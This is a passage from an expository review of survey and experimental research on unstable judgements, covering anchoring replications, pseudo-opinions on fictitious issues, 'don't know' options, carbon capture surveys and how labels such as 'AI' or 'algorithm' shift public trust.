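An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means people's answers moved as far as the anchor did. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes an experiment in which people said whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than either 70 or 2,000 miles, then estimated its length. The median estimate was 300 miles with the low anchor and 1,500 miles with the high one, so the index is (1,500 − 300)/(2,000 − 70), or 0.62.

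Ariely and colleagues published means rather than medians, so the index for their experiments is only approximate. For the scream it is (59.60 − 39.82)/(50 − 10), or 0.49. In the auction, where the anchors were 10 and 100 cents, bids averaged 43 and 130 cents across the three lengths of sound, which gives 87/90, or 0.97. The average bids differed by almost as much as the anchors, perhaps because each student could see the bids of others who had been given the same anchor.

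For the shop goods, the lowest and highest fifths of the digits lie around $10 and $90, which gives an index of about 0.49 for the keyboard but only 0.14 for the chocolates. The chocolates were not necessarily harder to anchor, because a low-priced good limits how high the index can go. If nobody would pay more than $20 for a box, the two groups' bids could differ by at most $20, and the index could not exceed 20/80, or 0.25. Comparisons of the index are therefore safest between experiments that used similar goods and anchors.

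### Attempts to repeat the results

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the shop-goods experiment with students in Los Angeles. They used random numbers from a computer as anchors because social security digits had raised privacy concerns in a pilot. In the original class, the correlations between anchor and price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. When 78 students in Los Angeles stated the most they would pay (willingness to pay, or WTP), all six correlations were slightly below zero. When students stated the lowest price at which they would sell (willingness to accept, or WTA), there was one clear correlation among six, for a financial calculator. They concluded that anchoring is probably real but small.

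A replication with the scream was slightly more successful. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) played the original sound to 116 students in Bologna, who asked for an average of 19.6 euro cents after the low anchor and 25.2 after the high one. The difference was in the expected direction, but chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.25). Like Ariely and colleagues, the team counted any price above 100 cents as 101, and the difference disappeared without that step.

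Maniadis and colleagues used the case to argue that researchers should be wary of surprising first results in general. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 teams each test a surprising idea, and ten of the ideas are true. If each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the teams will announce about eight real effects and four or five false ones, so roughly 64% of their announcements will be correct. About 97% of the effects that then survive one equally good replication will be real.

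In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued that the Bologna result was not a failure to replicate, because the data were too noisy to distinguish a zero effect from a large one. Nearly half of the students' prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them, and any rounding to the nearest 5 cents would hide small differences. The length of the sound also had a smaller effect in Bologna than in the original experiment, and the anchor's effect relative to that of length was about the same in both. Uri and colleagues added that the original p-values were mostly below 0.01, whereas reporting only successes tends to produce values just under 0.05. Maniadis and colleagues had themselves warned readers not to conclude much from one small experiment.

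Yoon and colleagues tried to find out why the shop-goods results differed so much. In an experiment with 116 students, they varied the source of the anchor (social security digits or a card from a shuffled deck) and the setting (a marketing class or a laboratory session). Neither made a detectable difference. On average, each extra dollar in the anchor added 19 cents to what students would pay. In a further experiment, they found no effect from introducing the task as a class exercise instead of as research. When they pooled their results with three earlier studies, the average correlation was 0.27. Of the five sets of results, only the Los Angeles study showed no sign of anchoring.

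Part of the reason may be that the Los Angeles students were willing to pay so little. If nearly everyone values a box of chocolates below $25, then anchors of $25 and $75 are both too high, and people have no reason to respond to them differently. Yoon and colleagues found stronger anchoring where the anchors spanned more of the prices people were willing to pay, but this explained only a small part of the difference between the studies' results.

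The table covers the two goods that recur. The keyboard rows compare the lowest fifth of anchors (around $10) with the highest fifth (around $90), and the sound rows compare anchors of 10 and 50 cents.

| Experiment | Answer at low anchor | Answer at high anchor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, Ariely and colleagues | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.49 |
| Keyboard, Yoon and colleagues | $36.66 | $48.48 | 0.15 |
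| Keyboard, Fudenberg and colleagues (medians) | $21.00 | $25.50 | 0.06 |
| Sound, Ariely and colleagues | 39.8 cents | 59.6 cents | 0.49 |
| Sound, Maniadis and colleagues | 19.6 euro cents | 25.2 euro cents | 0.14 |

With means in place of medians, the Los Angeles keyboard has an index of −0.03.

In 2020, economists at the University of Amsterdam published a much larger test, with 316 participants. Each participant rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether she would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then stated the lowest price she would accept. Because participants rolled the dice themselves, they could see that the price was random and not a hint about the wine. Each extra euro in the rolled price added about 2 cents to the lowest price participants would accept, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to +14 cents. The interval excludes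 both an effect of the original size and the average effect of 19 cents in the experiment with 116 students, although those students were buying and the Amsterdam participants were selling.

The Amsterdam team then reviewed 19 studies in which participants' answers had real consequences. They found no anchoring when people knew the number was random, but substantial anchoring when people might have thought it was informative. They put social security digits in the second group because about a third of participants in one earlier experiment had said the digits were informative. On this account, people who seem to be anchoring are often just misjudging which numbers are relevant.

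*Anchoring in Economics*, a broader analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, gives a less clear-cut answer. It combined 53 studies from 24 articles, including many in which no real money changed hands. The average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34), which means an anchor explains about 7% of the variation in people's prices, well below what the early studies suggested. The results varied far more between studies than chance would produce.

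Anchors related to the product, such as a price that another buyer had supposedly paid, had the strongest effect, with an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.21 for random anchors. Anchoring was weaker when the anchor was on a different scale from the answer, for instance a tax rate followed by a question about money. It also tended to be weaker when people were selling, though this depended on which other factors the analysis included. Financial incentives made no clear difference once Li and colleagues accounted for the other factors.

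The two reviews' apparent disagreement about random anchors is partly about what participants believed, because Li and colleagues counted social security digits as random. The shuffled cards are harder for the Amsterdam account to explain, because students who drew them showed as much anchoring as those who used their digits. The Amsterdam team replied, in effect, that the instructions for such experiments never ruled out a link between the card and the product's price.

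For surveys about new products, the dispute over random numbers such as dice rolls matters less than the result for relevant numbers. A respondent who reads that a care robot costs $2,000 may take the price as a sign of quality and raise her own offer. That is a sensible inference, not a bias, but her answer is still a poor guide to what she would have paid if the questionnaire had mentioned $500.

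### Whether unfamiliar goods are easier to anchor

People plausibly rely more on an anchor when they have never bought anything like the product. The most direct support comes from the Amsterdam review. In studies whose anchors were informative or might have seemed so, the effect was stronger for unfamiliar goods, such as unpleasant sounds and bad-tasting drinks, than for things like wine, chocolate and books. Only a few studies used plainly random anchors, and in those familiarity made no difference because the anchors had no effect.

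This evidence is thin. Studies of strange sounds differ from studies of chocolate in much besides familiarity. In the sound studies, participants usually state a minimum payment instead of a maximum price, the amounts are in cents instead of dollars, and a few research teams ran many of the studies. Li and colleagues did not include familiarity among the factors they compared. In the original experiments, going from a low to a high anchor raised prices by 76% for the shop goods and by 50% to 202% for the sounds, so even there the unfamiliar good did not always show the larger effect. Tufano's vinegar drink was surely unfamiliar, but anchoring had no effect on the prices people gave for it.

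Fudenberg and colleagues also tested simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, and found no anchoring in any of the six. They suggest that people have steadier values for risky choices because they are used to them. An earlier experiment found a correlation of 0.45 for a lottery with a 17% chance of $287 and an 83% chance of $18.50. But the main difference is that this lottery is harder to work out, so complexity may explain the contrast better than familiarity does.

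A better test would vary people's experience while keeping the product the same. Yoon and colleagues came close when they asked some participants, before showing them an anchor, to recall what they had paid for similar items. Remembering those prices did not weaken the anchor's effect. Bavolár and colleagues, whose 2017 experiment is among those that Li and colleagues pooled, likewise found that experience with a product did not affect anchoring, but that more relevant anchors had a stronger effect. On present evidence, how relevant a number seems predicts its influence better than how new the product is.

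### First impressions of sixteen inventions

People have to judge a new product's benefits and risks as well as its price. The affect heuristic implies that they base their judgements of benefit and risk on one general feeling about the product. Earlier tests used subjects such as nuclear power and pesticides, about which most people already had views. King and Slovic (2014), in *The Affect Heuristic in Early Judgments of Product Innovations*, used products that their participants had never seen.

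In their first study, 150 people each saw pictures and short descriptions of six products, drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and rated how risky and how beneficial each one was. One group had to keep a nine-digit number in mind, which left them less capacity for careful thought. Another group listed and ranked each product's risks and benefits before rating it. A control group only rated the products.

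Across the products, the average correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −0.43 for people remembering a number, −0.42 for the control group and −0.22 for people who had listed reasons. Because the control group's ratings resembled those of people with little attention to spare, King and Slovic infer that people normally judge new products by feeling. They also infer that listing reasons makes people treat risk and benefit as separate matters.

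Noisier ratings could also explain the weaker correlation, since Wilson and his colleagues had found that giving reasons first can make answers less reliable. If making lists cut the reliability of both ratings by about half, that alone would weaken the correlation from −0.42 to roughly −0.22, even if both ratings still reflected a single feeling. Nobody in this study rated the same product twice, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

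The second study comes closer to showing cause and effect. Another 150 people rated three products, called Power Mat, Vaccine Strips and Simple GPS, then spent about half an hour on unrelated tasks. Next, they read that the products' risks were high or low, or that their benefits were high or low, and rated the products again. Each text mentioned only risks or only benefits.

The information moved the targeted rating in the intended direction 59% of the time. In those cases, the other rating moved in the direction predicted by the general feeling 62% of the time, stayed the same 21%, and moved in the opposite direction 17%. For example, someone who now thought Vaccine Strips were riskier usually also thought they were less useful. When the targeted rating didn't change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 39% of the time and in the opposite direction 30%. These last two figures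 roughly indicate how much ratings drift without a new feeling, and the gap between them is much smaller than the gap between 62% and 17%.

Information about high risk raised people's risk ratings in 75% of cases, but information about high benefits raised benefit ratings in only 43%. Two of the twelve combinations of product and message did not fit the predicted pattern, and both involved benefits.

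In their last study, King and Slovic gave 42 participants no facts about three products. They told some that most people in an earlier study had liked the products, told others that most had disliked them, and told a control group nothing. People who heard about the dislike rated the products 6.7 for overall favourability on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.3 for those who heard that others liked them and 8.1 for the control group. They also rated the risks about as high as the benefits, while the other two groups rated the benefits about four points higher than the risks. Hearing that most people disliked a product could suggest that it has a hidden flaw, so some participants may have been reasoning about the products as well as liking them less.

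The control group gave nearly the same ratings as the people who had heard praise, which suggests that people tend to like new products by default. King and Slovic point out that risk and benefit ratings moved together more often than in Finucane and colleagues' older study (62% of cases compared with 45%). But the two studies used different people, topics and information, so these experiments do not show that novelty strengthens the link between judged risk and judged benefit.

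### What kind of practice steadies a preference

If first answers are so easy to push around, the next thing to ask is what people need before their answers settle down. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, tried to separate the effects of reading about a product, trying it and having to choose. They again used unpleasant sounds, which varied in loudness and length and earned the listener different numbers of points towards payment. They gave 84 students one of four kinds of first experience, each with twenty rounds:

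- reading descriptions of the sounds;
- reading the descriptions and hearing the sounds;
- making easy choices between two sounds that were identical except that one earned fewer points, and hearing the chosen one;
- making hard choices, in which each sound was better in some way, and hearing the chosen one.

All the students then chose between every pair of ten new sounds, 45 choices in total, and heard each sound they chose. Finally, they divided 100 points among the ten sounds to show how much they liked each one. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a choice as a violation if the student later gave the chosen sound fewer points than the alternative. Choosing at random would produce violations about half the time.

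Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilised preferences fastest, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because none of the planned comparisons between groups in total violations was statistically significant. Their case depends on how each group changed over the 45 choices. Among students who had only heard the sounds, violations fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. The groups that had read descriptions or made easy choices also improved significantly, but students who had made hard choices showed no significant trend. The researchers interpret this to mean that these students had already done most of their learning.

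However, the students who had made easy choices felt surest of their preferences in the main task, and those who had made hard choices felt least sure. Picking the obviously better of two sounds apparently made students think they knew what they wanted, although they had not had to decide how much extra noise they would accept for more points. A product demonstration in which the new device is better in every way might likewise make people confident in a preference they have not yet had to test.

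Two further studies used familiar products, one to test the effect of a single choice and the other to test repeated choices. In the first, 182 students either chose between two products or only read about them, then estimated how much each feature mattered and gave a range for each estimate. Those who had chosen gave slightly narrower ranges, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.055). In the second, 39 students made twelve choices, each among three microwave ovens, and rated all the ovens at the end. Over the twelve rounds they chose faster and became more certain about how much price, capacity and power mattered. In the first six rounds, 60% of their choices were ovens that they later rated below another on offer, compared with 49% in the last six.

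Repeated choice therefore seems to steady people's preferences more than a single question does, but the improvement was modest. Random picks among three ovens would produce violations about 67% of the time, so even the later choices often disagreed with the final ratings. The later choices were also made closer in time to the final rating. If the students' tastes had simply drifted throughout the session, those choices would have matched the rating best even if their preferences had not become steadier.

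Practice also makes people's answers steadier, but those answers may still depend on where they started. The people who priced the scream nine times kept their prices in proportion, and the gap between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups remained. In Amsterdam, participants valued their wine again after trading it with others, and their prices moved closer to their trading group's average, with the typical distance from it falling from €2.06 to €1.64. A count of violations would miss both kinds of influence, because it only compares each person's answers with each other. Someone who had chosen among a dozen care robots might rank them very consistently and still name a price influenced by the first figure she saw or by the people she had been bargaining with.

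## Surveys about things respondents have never heard of

The people who priced the scream had heard it, and those who judged the sixteen inventions had seen a picture and a short description of each. But survey respondents often get little more than a name, and many answer anyway. When someone gives a substantive answer about something they know nothing about, researchers call it a pseudo-opinion, or a nonattitude. Researchers have studied how often people give such answers, and how they arrive at them, by asking the public to judge made-up laws, agencies and foundations.

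### Steady totals, shifting individuals

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions about government policy. Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. The overall split between the two sides barely changed from one interview to the next.

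Six invented respondents show how both can happen. Ann and Bob have fixed views, while the other four toss a coin at each interview.

| Respondent | 1956 | 1958 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (fixed view) | for | for | for |
| Bob (fixed view) | against | against | against |
| Carla (coin) | for | for | for |
| Dan (coin) | for | against | against |
| Eve (coin) | against | for | against |
| Frank (coin) | against | against | for |
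| **Total in favour** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

The totals show no change, but only four of the six people repeat their answer between any two interviews, which gives a retest correlation of 0.33. The correlation is the same over four years as over two because each coin flip is independent of the earlier ones. If people were changing their minds gradually, with a correlation of 0.33 over each two-year gap, the four-year correlation would be about 0.11 (0.33 × 0.33). In the real data, people's answers from 1956 and 1958 predicted their 1960 answers equally well.

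If Carla's three coin tosses happen to land the same way, her answers look just like Ann's. Converse could not identify the Carlas, but he could estimate how many there should be, so he could test whether only coin-tossers ever change sides. If so, people who switched between the first two interviews should give third answers unrelated to their second. People who did not switch are a mixture of Anns and Carlas, so their second and third answers should correlate to a degree he could calculate.

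Converse tested this model on the question of whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, an abstract question that he thought few people had ever considered. He predicted correlations of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the rest, and found 0.004 and 0.49. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. Other questions fitted the model less well, and he supposed that a few people had really changed their minds about those.

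Correlations would also stay level over time if everyone had a fixed opinion and the questions measured it badly, with a fresh error at each interview. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews several critics who preferred this explanation. Converse had anticipated this objection, noting that people with a special interest in a subject gave much steadier answers to the same questions, which is hard to explain if the wording was at fault. He also estimated that about nine in ten members of Congress would take the same side after two years. That argument is weaker because, as Smith points out, Converse had not interviewed politicians repeatedly, and his questions to them were often worded differently.

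Freeder, Lenz and Turney separated the explanations more clearly in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2018). They sorted American and British respondents by whether they knew where the parties or candidates stood on an issue, and averaged each person's answers to several questions to reduce measurement error. On sets of four economic questions, the average retest correlation was 0.82 among people who placed the parties correctly every time and 0.34 among those who never did. If bad questions were the main problem, averaging over more of them should have made everyone's answers more stable, but it hardly helped the people who knew none of the positions.

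Even among people who knew the parties' positions, answers were mostly stable only for those who agreed with their own party. Freeder and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. They leave open whether people copy their party or choose it because of an issue they care about. Someone judging an unfamiliar product usually has no party position to copy and hasn't cared about the product before, so the share of people with stable views of such products is probably even lower.

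### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Researchers can ask about something they have made up, which avoids the argument over whether a person who changes sides had an opinion to begin with. In 1980, George Bishop and three colleagues reported that 33% of people in the Cincinnati area took a side on an imaginary piece of legislation. The same year, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported that 26% to 31% of a national sample gave opinions on two real but extremely obscure bills.

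In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) ran a split-ballot experiment with three fictitious issues, then repeated it. They concluded that people answer such questions largely because of pressure from how interviewers ask them and respond to a "don't know". For example, asking again after a "don't know" makes it harder to keep declining.

*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that people in Britain who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a policy that didn't exist. People who knew more about politics were less likely to, though that effect was weaker. The link with interest was stronger when interviewers asked about interest first, perhaps because people who have just said they follow politics feel they should have a view. If the pattern carries over to products, people who call themselves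 technology enthusiasts may be the most likely to rate a device they have never heard of, especially if they have just been asked how much they enjoy new technology.

Published rates of pseudo-opinions range from about 10% to about 70%. One of the highest figures comes from a 1951 book on survey questions and concerns an imaginary Metallic Metals Act. That figure is doubtful because Schuman and Presser concluded that it was apocryphal. But two German researchers also found a rate of about 70% in 2019, and a later German experiment helps explain how rates can differ so much.

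In *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (2023), Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues asked 1,288 members of an online panel whether their opinion of each of 14 organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight were real, including Greenpeace and the United Nations, and the team had made up the other six. A random half of the respondents saw a "don't know" option. The other half could skip a question by clicking "continue", but nobody pointed this out.

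| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion, no "don't know" option | Gave an opinion, "don't know" offered | Positive share of opinions, no "don't know" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 86% | 63% | 80% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% | 83% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% | 50% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% | 66% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% | 66% |
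| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 40% | 7% | 58% |

The rates in this survey range from 7% to 86%, a wider span than in all the earlier studies combined. Offering a "don't know" option lowered the chance of a pseudo-opinion by 35 to 39 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The name had a larger effect. People were 52 to 57 points less likely to judge the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, whose name gives no hint of its purpose, than the Environmental Court.

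Studies differ in other ways that could affect the rate of pseudo-opinions, such as whether an interviewer is present and whether respondents can choose a middle answer. Sturgis and Smith let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed the policy, and only about 10% to 15% gave pseudo-opinions.

Respondents can infer about as much from the name "robotic care assistant" as from "Environmental Court." They would probably rate a "robotic care assistant" much more readily than the same machine under a brand name, even if they knew equally little about both.

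### Coin-flips and quick guesses

In Converse's account, respondents without an opinion pick a side at random to oblige the interviewer or get through the questionnaire. Schuman and Presser proposed instead that people guess what the unfamiliar thing is and answer sincerely about their guess, which researchers call imputed meaning. One of the obscure bills they asked about was the Monetary Control Bill. Some of Tourangeau and Rasinski's respondents apparently supported it as an anti-inflation measure, but Smith points out that it dealt with bank regulation.

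People asked about something they have never heard of may answer at random, which makes their answers noise. But they may instead guess what the term means and give a real opinion about that, and a researcher who knew what they had in mind could still learn from their answers. For instance, a rating of an unknown nanotechnology might reflect how someone feels about new technology in general.

Schuman and Presser favored imputed meaning over random answering for two reasons. Nearly two-thirds of the people with an opinion on the other bill, the Agricultural Trade Act, supported it, whereas random answers would have split about evenly. And most of the 35 respondents they recorded made remarks as they tried to work out what the question meant.

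Andersen and colleagues find this unconvincing. People who just want to finish may tend to agree with whatever they read, which would also produce a lopsided result, and people talking to an interviewer may want to look thoughtful. But a general habit of agreeing cannot easily explain Andersen and colleagues' own percentages. Someone who always clicks "positive" would do so for every name, yet 80% of the opinions about the Environmental Court were positive, compared with 50% for the German Nuclear Forum. Nor does an even split prove that people are answering at random. Respondents may have recognised that the Nuclear Forum had something to do with nuclear power and disagreed about nuclear power itself.

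To test the explanations more directly, Andersen and colleagues timed the answers, expecting people who worked out a meaning to take longer. The average answer took about three seconds, and 90% came within 5.25 seconds. A pseudo-opinion was about 1 percentage point less likely for each second a person took beyond their usual time, and 3 to 4 points less likely among people whose usual time was a second longer than other people's. The team concludes that pseudo-opinions come mainly from satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with as little effort as possible.

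These effects are small compared with those of the name, and a quick answer can still rest on a guess. Within a second or two, a respondent can read "Environmental Court", think of protecting the environment and feel favourable. Andersen and colleagues accept something like this, since they describe respondents as interpreting the names in a cursory, automatic way. They also found signs that pseudo-opinions became more common again among the slowest respondents, though they had too few slow answers to be sure.

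The link with speed was not detectably different when respondents had a "don't know" option. This counts against another possible objection, that declining to answer simply took longer because people without the option had to realise they could skip. Nobody asked the respondents what they had thought the organisations were, so their guesses are unknown. On balance, most of these answers look like hasty reactions to the words in a name, though answering at random is more plausible for names that suggest nothing.

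### What a "don't know" option changes

Many survey organisations leave out a "don't know" option because of an influential 2002 study by Jon Krosnick and colleagues. They found that offering it encourages people with opinions to avoid the effort of expressing them, and shrinks the sample without improving the answers.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this advice online with 4,810 Americans and eight real political issues. Respondents without a "don't know" option could skip questions, but did so only 10 times in 19,240. With the option, people declined to take a side 15% of the time. On the estate tax, 38.5% said they did not know. One respondent chose "don't know" on that tax, later got the same question without the option, and wrote in to say that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

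People who had a "don't know" option were more certain of the opinions they gave than people who didn't, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. This suggests that the option removed some of the least certain answers, which we would not expect if people chose it out of laziness.

The effect of offering a "don't know" option depends on which results a researcher reports. Among people who took a side, the balance between support and opposition moved by at most 3 points, and on most issues the change could have been due to chance. As a share of all respondents, average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8%. Results for particular groups could change more. Among the people who knew least about politics, about half of those with an opinion wanted to keep the estate tax when there was no "don't know" option, compared with 39% when there was.

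A single "don't know" option can combine people who have never thought about care robots with people who have thought about them and are torn. Smith reports that in American election surveys from 1956 and 1960, torn respondents made up 34% and 41% of those who took no side.

### Grading carbon capture twice in twelve minutes

New technologies, unlike the invented organisations, are real, and people may one day have to live with them. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means trapping the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and storing it so that it does not reach the atmosphere. *Pseudo-opinions on CCS technologies* (Daamen, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues, 2006) reported two Dutch surveys about six CCS technologies, with 327 respondents in December 2004 and 300 in November 2005. Respondents used their home computers to say whether they had heard of each technology and then to grade it from 1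 to 10 or choose "no opinion".

In the first survey, 76% of respondents had no idea what "CO2 capture, transport and storage" meant, and 38% could not identify carbon dioxide as a greenhouse gas. The survey asked about six technologies, and the share who had never heard of each one ranged from 65% to 91%. The least familiar was a method of extracting methane by storing captured carbon dioxide in coal beds. Of all respondents, 56% said they had never heard of it and then graded it in the next question, while 35.5% had never heard of it and chose "no opinion". For each of the six technologies, between 40% and 56% of all respondents graded it just after saying it was new to them. In the second survey, this share averaged 50%.

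All these people could have chosen "no opinion", so offering that option only partly prevents people from giving opinions on things they have never heard of. The labels may have made it tempting to answer. One was "large modern coal fired power stations" with capture and storage, and a respondent who had never heard of capture and storage could still have feelings about coal.

About twelve minutes later, the respondents graded the technologies again. In the first survey, the correlations between the first and second grades ranged from 0.32 to 0.48, and most were close to 0.35. A correlation of 0.35 means that the first grades accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the second. Converse's political questions had produced correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 after two years, on a slightly different measure. The Dutch respondents might have remembered some of their first grades, which should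 have raised the correlations. These correlations include the minority who had heard of each technology, so they do not measure the stability of pseudo-opinions alone.

The correlations between the two gradings also reflect more than the instability of uninformed answers, because respondents in the first survey read some information between the gradings. This information explained how energy use contributes to global warming and stated that each of the six technologies could cut Dutch emissions by 20% by 2030. Raising everyone's grades equally would not have lowered the correlation, but the information probably affected people differently, since someone who had not known what carbon dioxide does had more to learn than someone who had. Some of the changes in grades may therefore have been sensible responses to the information.

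The first survey gives clearer evidence about the averages. All six rose, though the smallest rise could have been due to chance. The information gave no reason to prefer one technology to another, yet their order changed. The coal-bed method rose from 5.61 to 6.45, moving from last place to second. Small-scale hydrogen production for vehicles fell from second place to joint last, although its average rose slightly, from 6.11 to 6.22. An official using the averages to choose between these two would have made the opposite choice twelve minutes later, although the gaps between the technologies were small.

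In the second survey, respondents did an unrelated, slightly annoying task between the gradings instead of receiving information about carbon capture. Their average grades fell a little for four of the six technologies, which cannot be a response to new facts. Daamen and colleagues attribute the fall to worse moods, but they report no measurement of mood and no comparison group that skipped the task. Boredom with grading the same six technologies again could have had the same effect. This survey was better suited than the first to measuring how much uninformed grades change from one grading to the next, but the team reports separate correlations for each technology only for the first survey.

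Daamen and colleagues go too far in calling the grades "totally worthless" for predicting how the Dutch public will evaluate these technologies, since a correlation of 0.35 is low but above zero. The average grades also stayed near 6 out of 10, though people answering at random, like Converse's coin-tossers, would produce steady averages too. Neither result shows whether people who know almost nothing would give similar grades after learning more, but the team also gave another 995 people expert information before asking for their opinions.

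## How wording, framing and question order change answers about new technologies and AI

The Dutch respondents changed their grades for carbon capture within twelve minutes, although the question was the same both times. Split-ballot experiments change the question instead. New wording or an opening argument may change how people feel about a technology, but it may also make them think of a different one or give them information they did not have.

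### Other names for the same system

Companies use software to screen job applicants, plan shifts and assess staff, and people call it an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the name matters. They first gave each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten names with no further information, and had them rate whatever it brought to mind on five-point scales. Familiarity averaged 4.34 for "computer", 2.98 for "artificial intelligence" and 2.29 for "sophisticated statistical model". The name accounted for 44% of the variation in familiarity, 36% in how clearly people could picture the thing, and 18% in how competent they thought it was.

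These effects are large but unsurprising, since a computer is more familiar than a statistical model. The same people then said whether the system they had in mind would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. For these comparisons, none of the other nine names produced answers detectably different from those for "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to treat every name as meaning "not a human".

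In a second experiment, 622 people each read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version a decision-maker assigned him maintenance jobs in a factory, and in the other it evaluated his work in a call centre from recordings. Within each version, only the name of the decision-maker varied. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Decision-maker | Trust when evaluating staff | Trust when assigning work |
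|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

The task affected trust more than the name did. People trusted "artificial intelligence" 2.46 points more to assign work than to evaluate staff, while trust differed by at most 1.19 points between the six machine names within a task. Of the six, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" most to evaluate staff and least to assign work.

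Each average comes from only 40 to 48 people, so the difference between any two has a standard error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, and many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Langer and colleagues write that people trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" overall, but the comparison they report applies only to evaluating staff, and "algorithm" scored slightly lower for assigning work. The names made no detectable difference to a seven-question measure of how just the procedure was, perhaps because the effects on individual questions cancelled out.

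The stories came from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who had found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign factory work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four names, people trusted the system significantly less than a manager. As they argue, the choice of name can therefore determine whether a finding replicates. But it cannot fully explain the different results here, because "algorithm" was Lee's own word and was one of the four names that produced lower trust.

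Zhang and Dafoe (2019) looked at how a technology's name affects which products people associate with it. Their survey of 2,000 Americans, published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, randomly gave each person the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and a list of ten applications that might use it. The term affected how often people ticked every application except social robots, and the nine affected included Google Search, driverless cars and Netflix recommendations. On average, people asked about automation ticked about one more application than people asked about AI, and those asked about robotics ticked about half an application fewer than the AI group.

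Some people who were asked about robotics failed to tick items containing the word "robots". Their completion times tended to suggest that they were not paying attention. Such carelessness hides differences between terms, so the true differences may be larger than those measured.

In the same survey, however, using "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" made no detectable difference to how strongly people agreed that the technology should be carefully managed. The averages differed by less than a tenth of a point (p = 0.15). This is compatible with the first result, because about 82% of Americans agreed with the statement, and someone who wants all powerful machines managed carefully will agree whichever one she pictures. The name should matter more when people would give different answers about the things it might refer to.

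When changing a question doesn't change the answers, respondents may be ignoring the change. Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, specifying a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period at all. The answers were about the same in all four groups, and about a quarter of each group said they did not know. Respondents may have expected the same balance of jobs at every date, or they may have reported a general feeling about AI and jobs and ignored the number, much as people ignore an attribute they find hard to evaluate.

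### Definitions

If people may picture different things when they hear a technology's name, an obvious remedy is to define it. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which 250 people rated nine statements about AI, answered some unrelated questions, read one of five definitions and then rated the nine statements again. All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Participants' understanding improved on average, and 21% said their idea of AI had changed.

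Every participant saw a definition, so the pilot cannot show how much answers would have changed just because people answered the same nine questions twice. The questions also overlap somewhat with the definitions. One of the two most effective definitions told people that AI lacks awareness or consciousness, and one of the nine statements was that AI can develop a consciousness. Someone who disagreed more with that statement the second time might have learned something about AI, or might only have remembered the definition they had just read.

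How a survey defines AI also affects the answers. A respondent who reads that AI finds patterns in data may think of a spam filter, while one who reads that it does tasks humans normally do may think of losing her job. Pew Research Center (2025) defined AI in the second way, with recognising speech and pictures as examples, before asking respondents how much they had heard about it. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about awareness without defining AI. A change in awareness between the two surveys could therefore be partly a change in what people thought the question covered. Giving the definition to a random half of one sample would show how much it changes reported awareness.

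### Arguments placed before the question

In the strict sense, a frame changes the wording of a claim but not the facts. "The robot gives the right reminder 95% of the time" and "the robot gives the wrong reminder 5% of the time" are the same claim, so people who like only the first robot are inconsistent. Most experiments on new technologies use a looser kind of frame, called an emphasis frame, which draws attention to a benefit or a risk. If respondents didn't already know about that benefit or risk, it is reasonable for them to change their answers.

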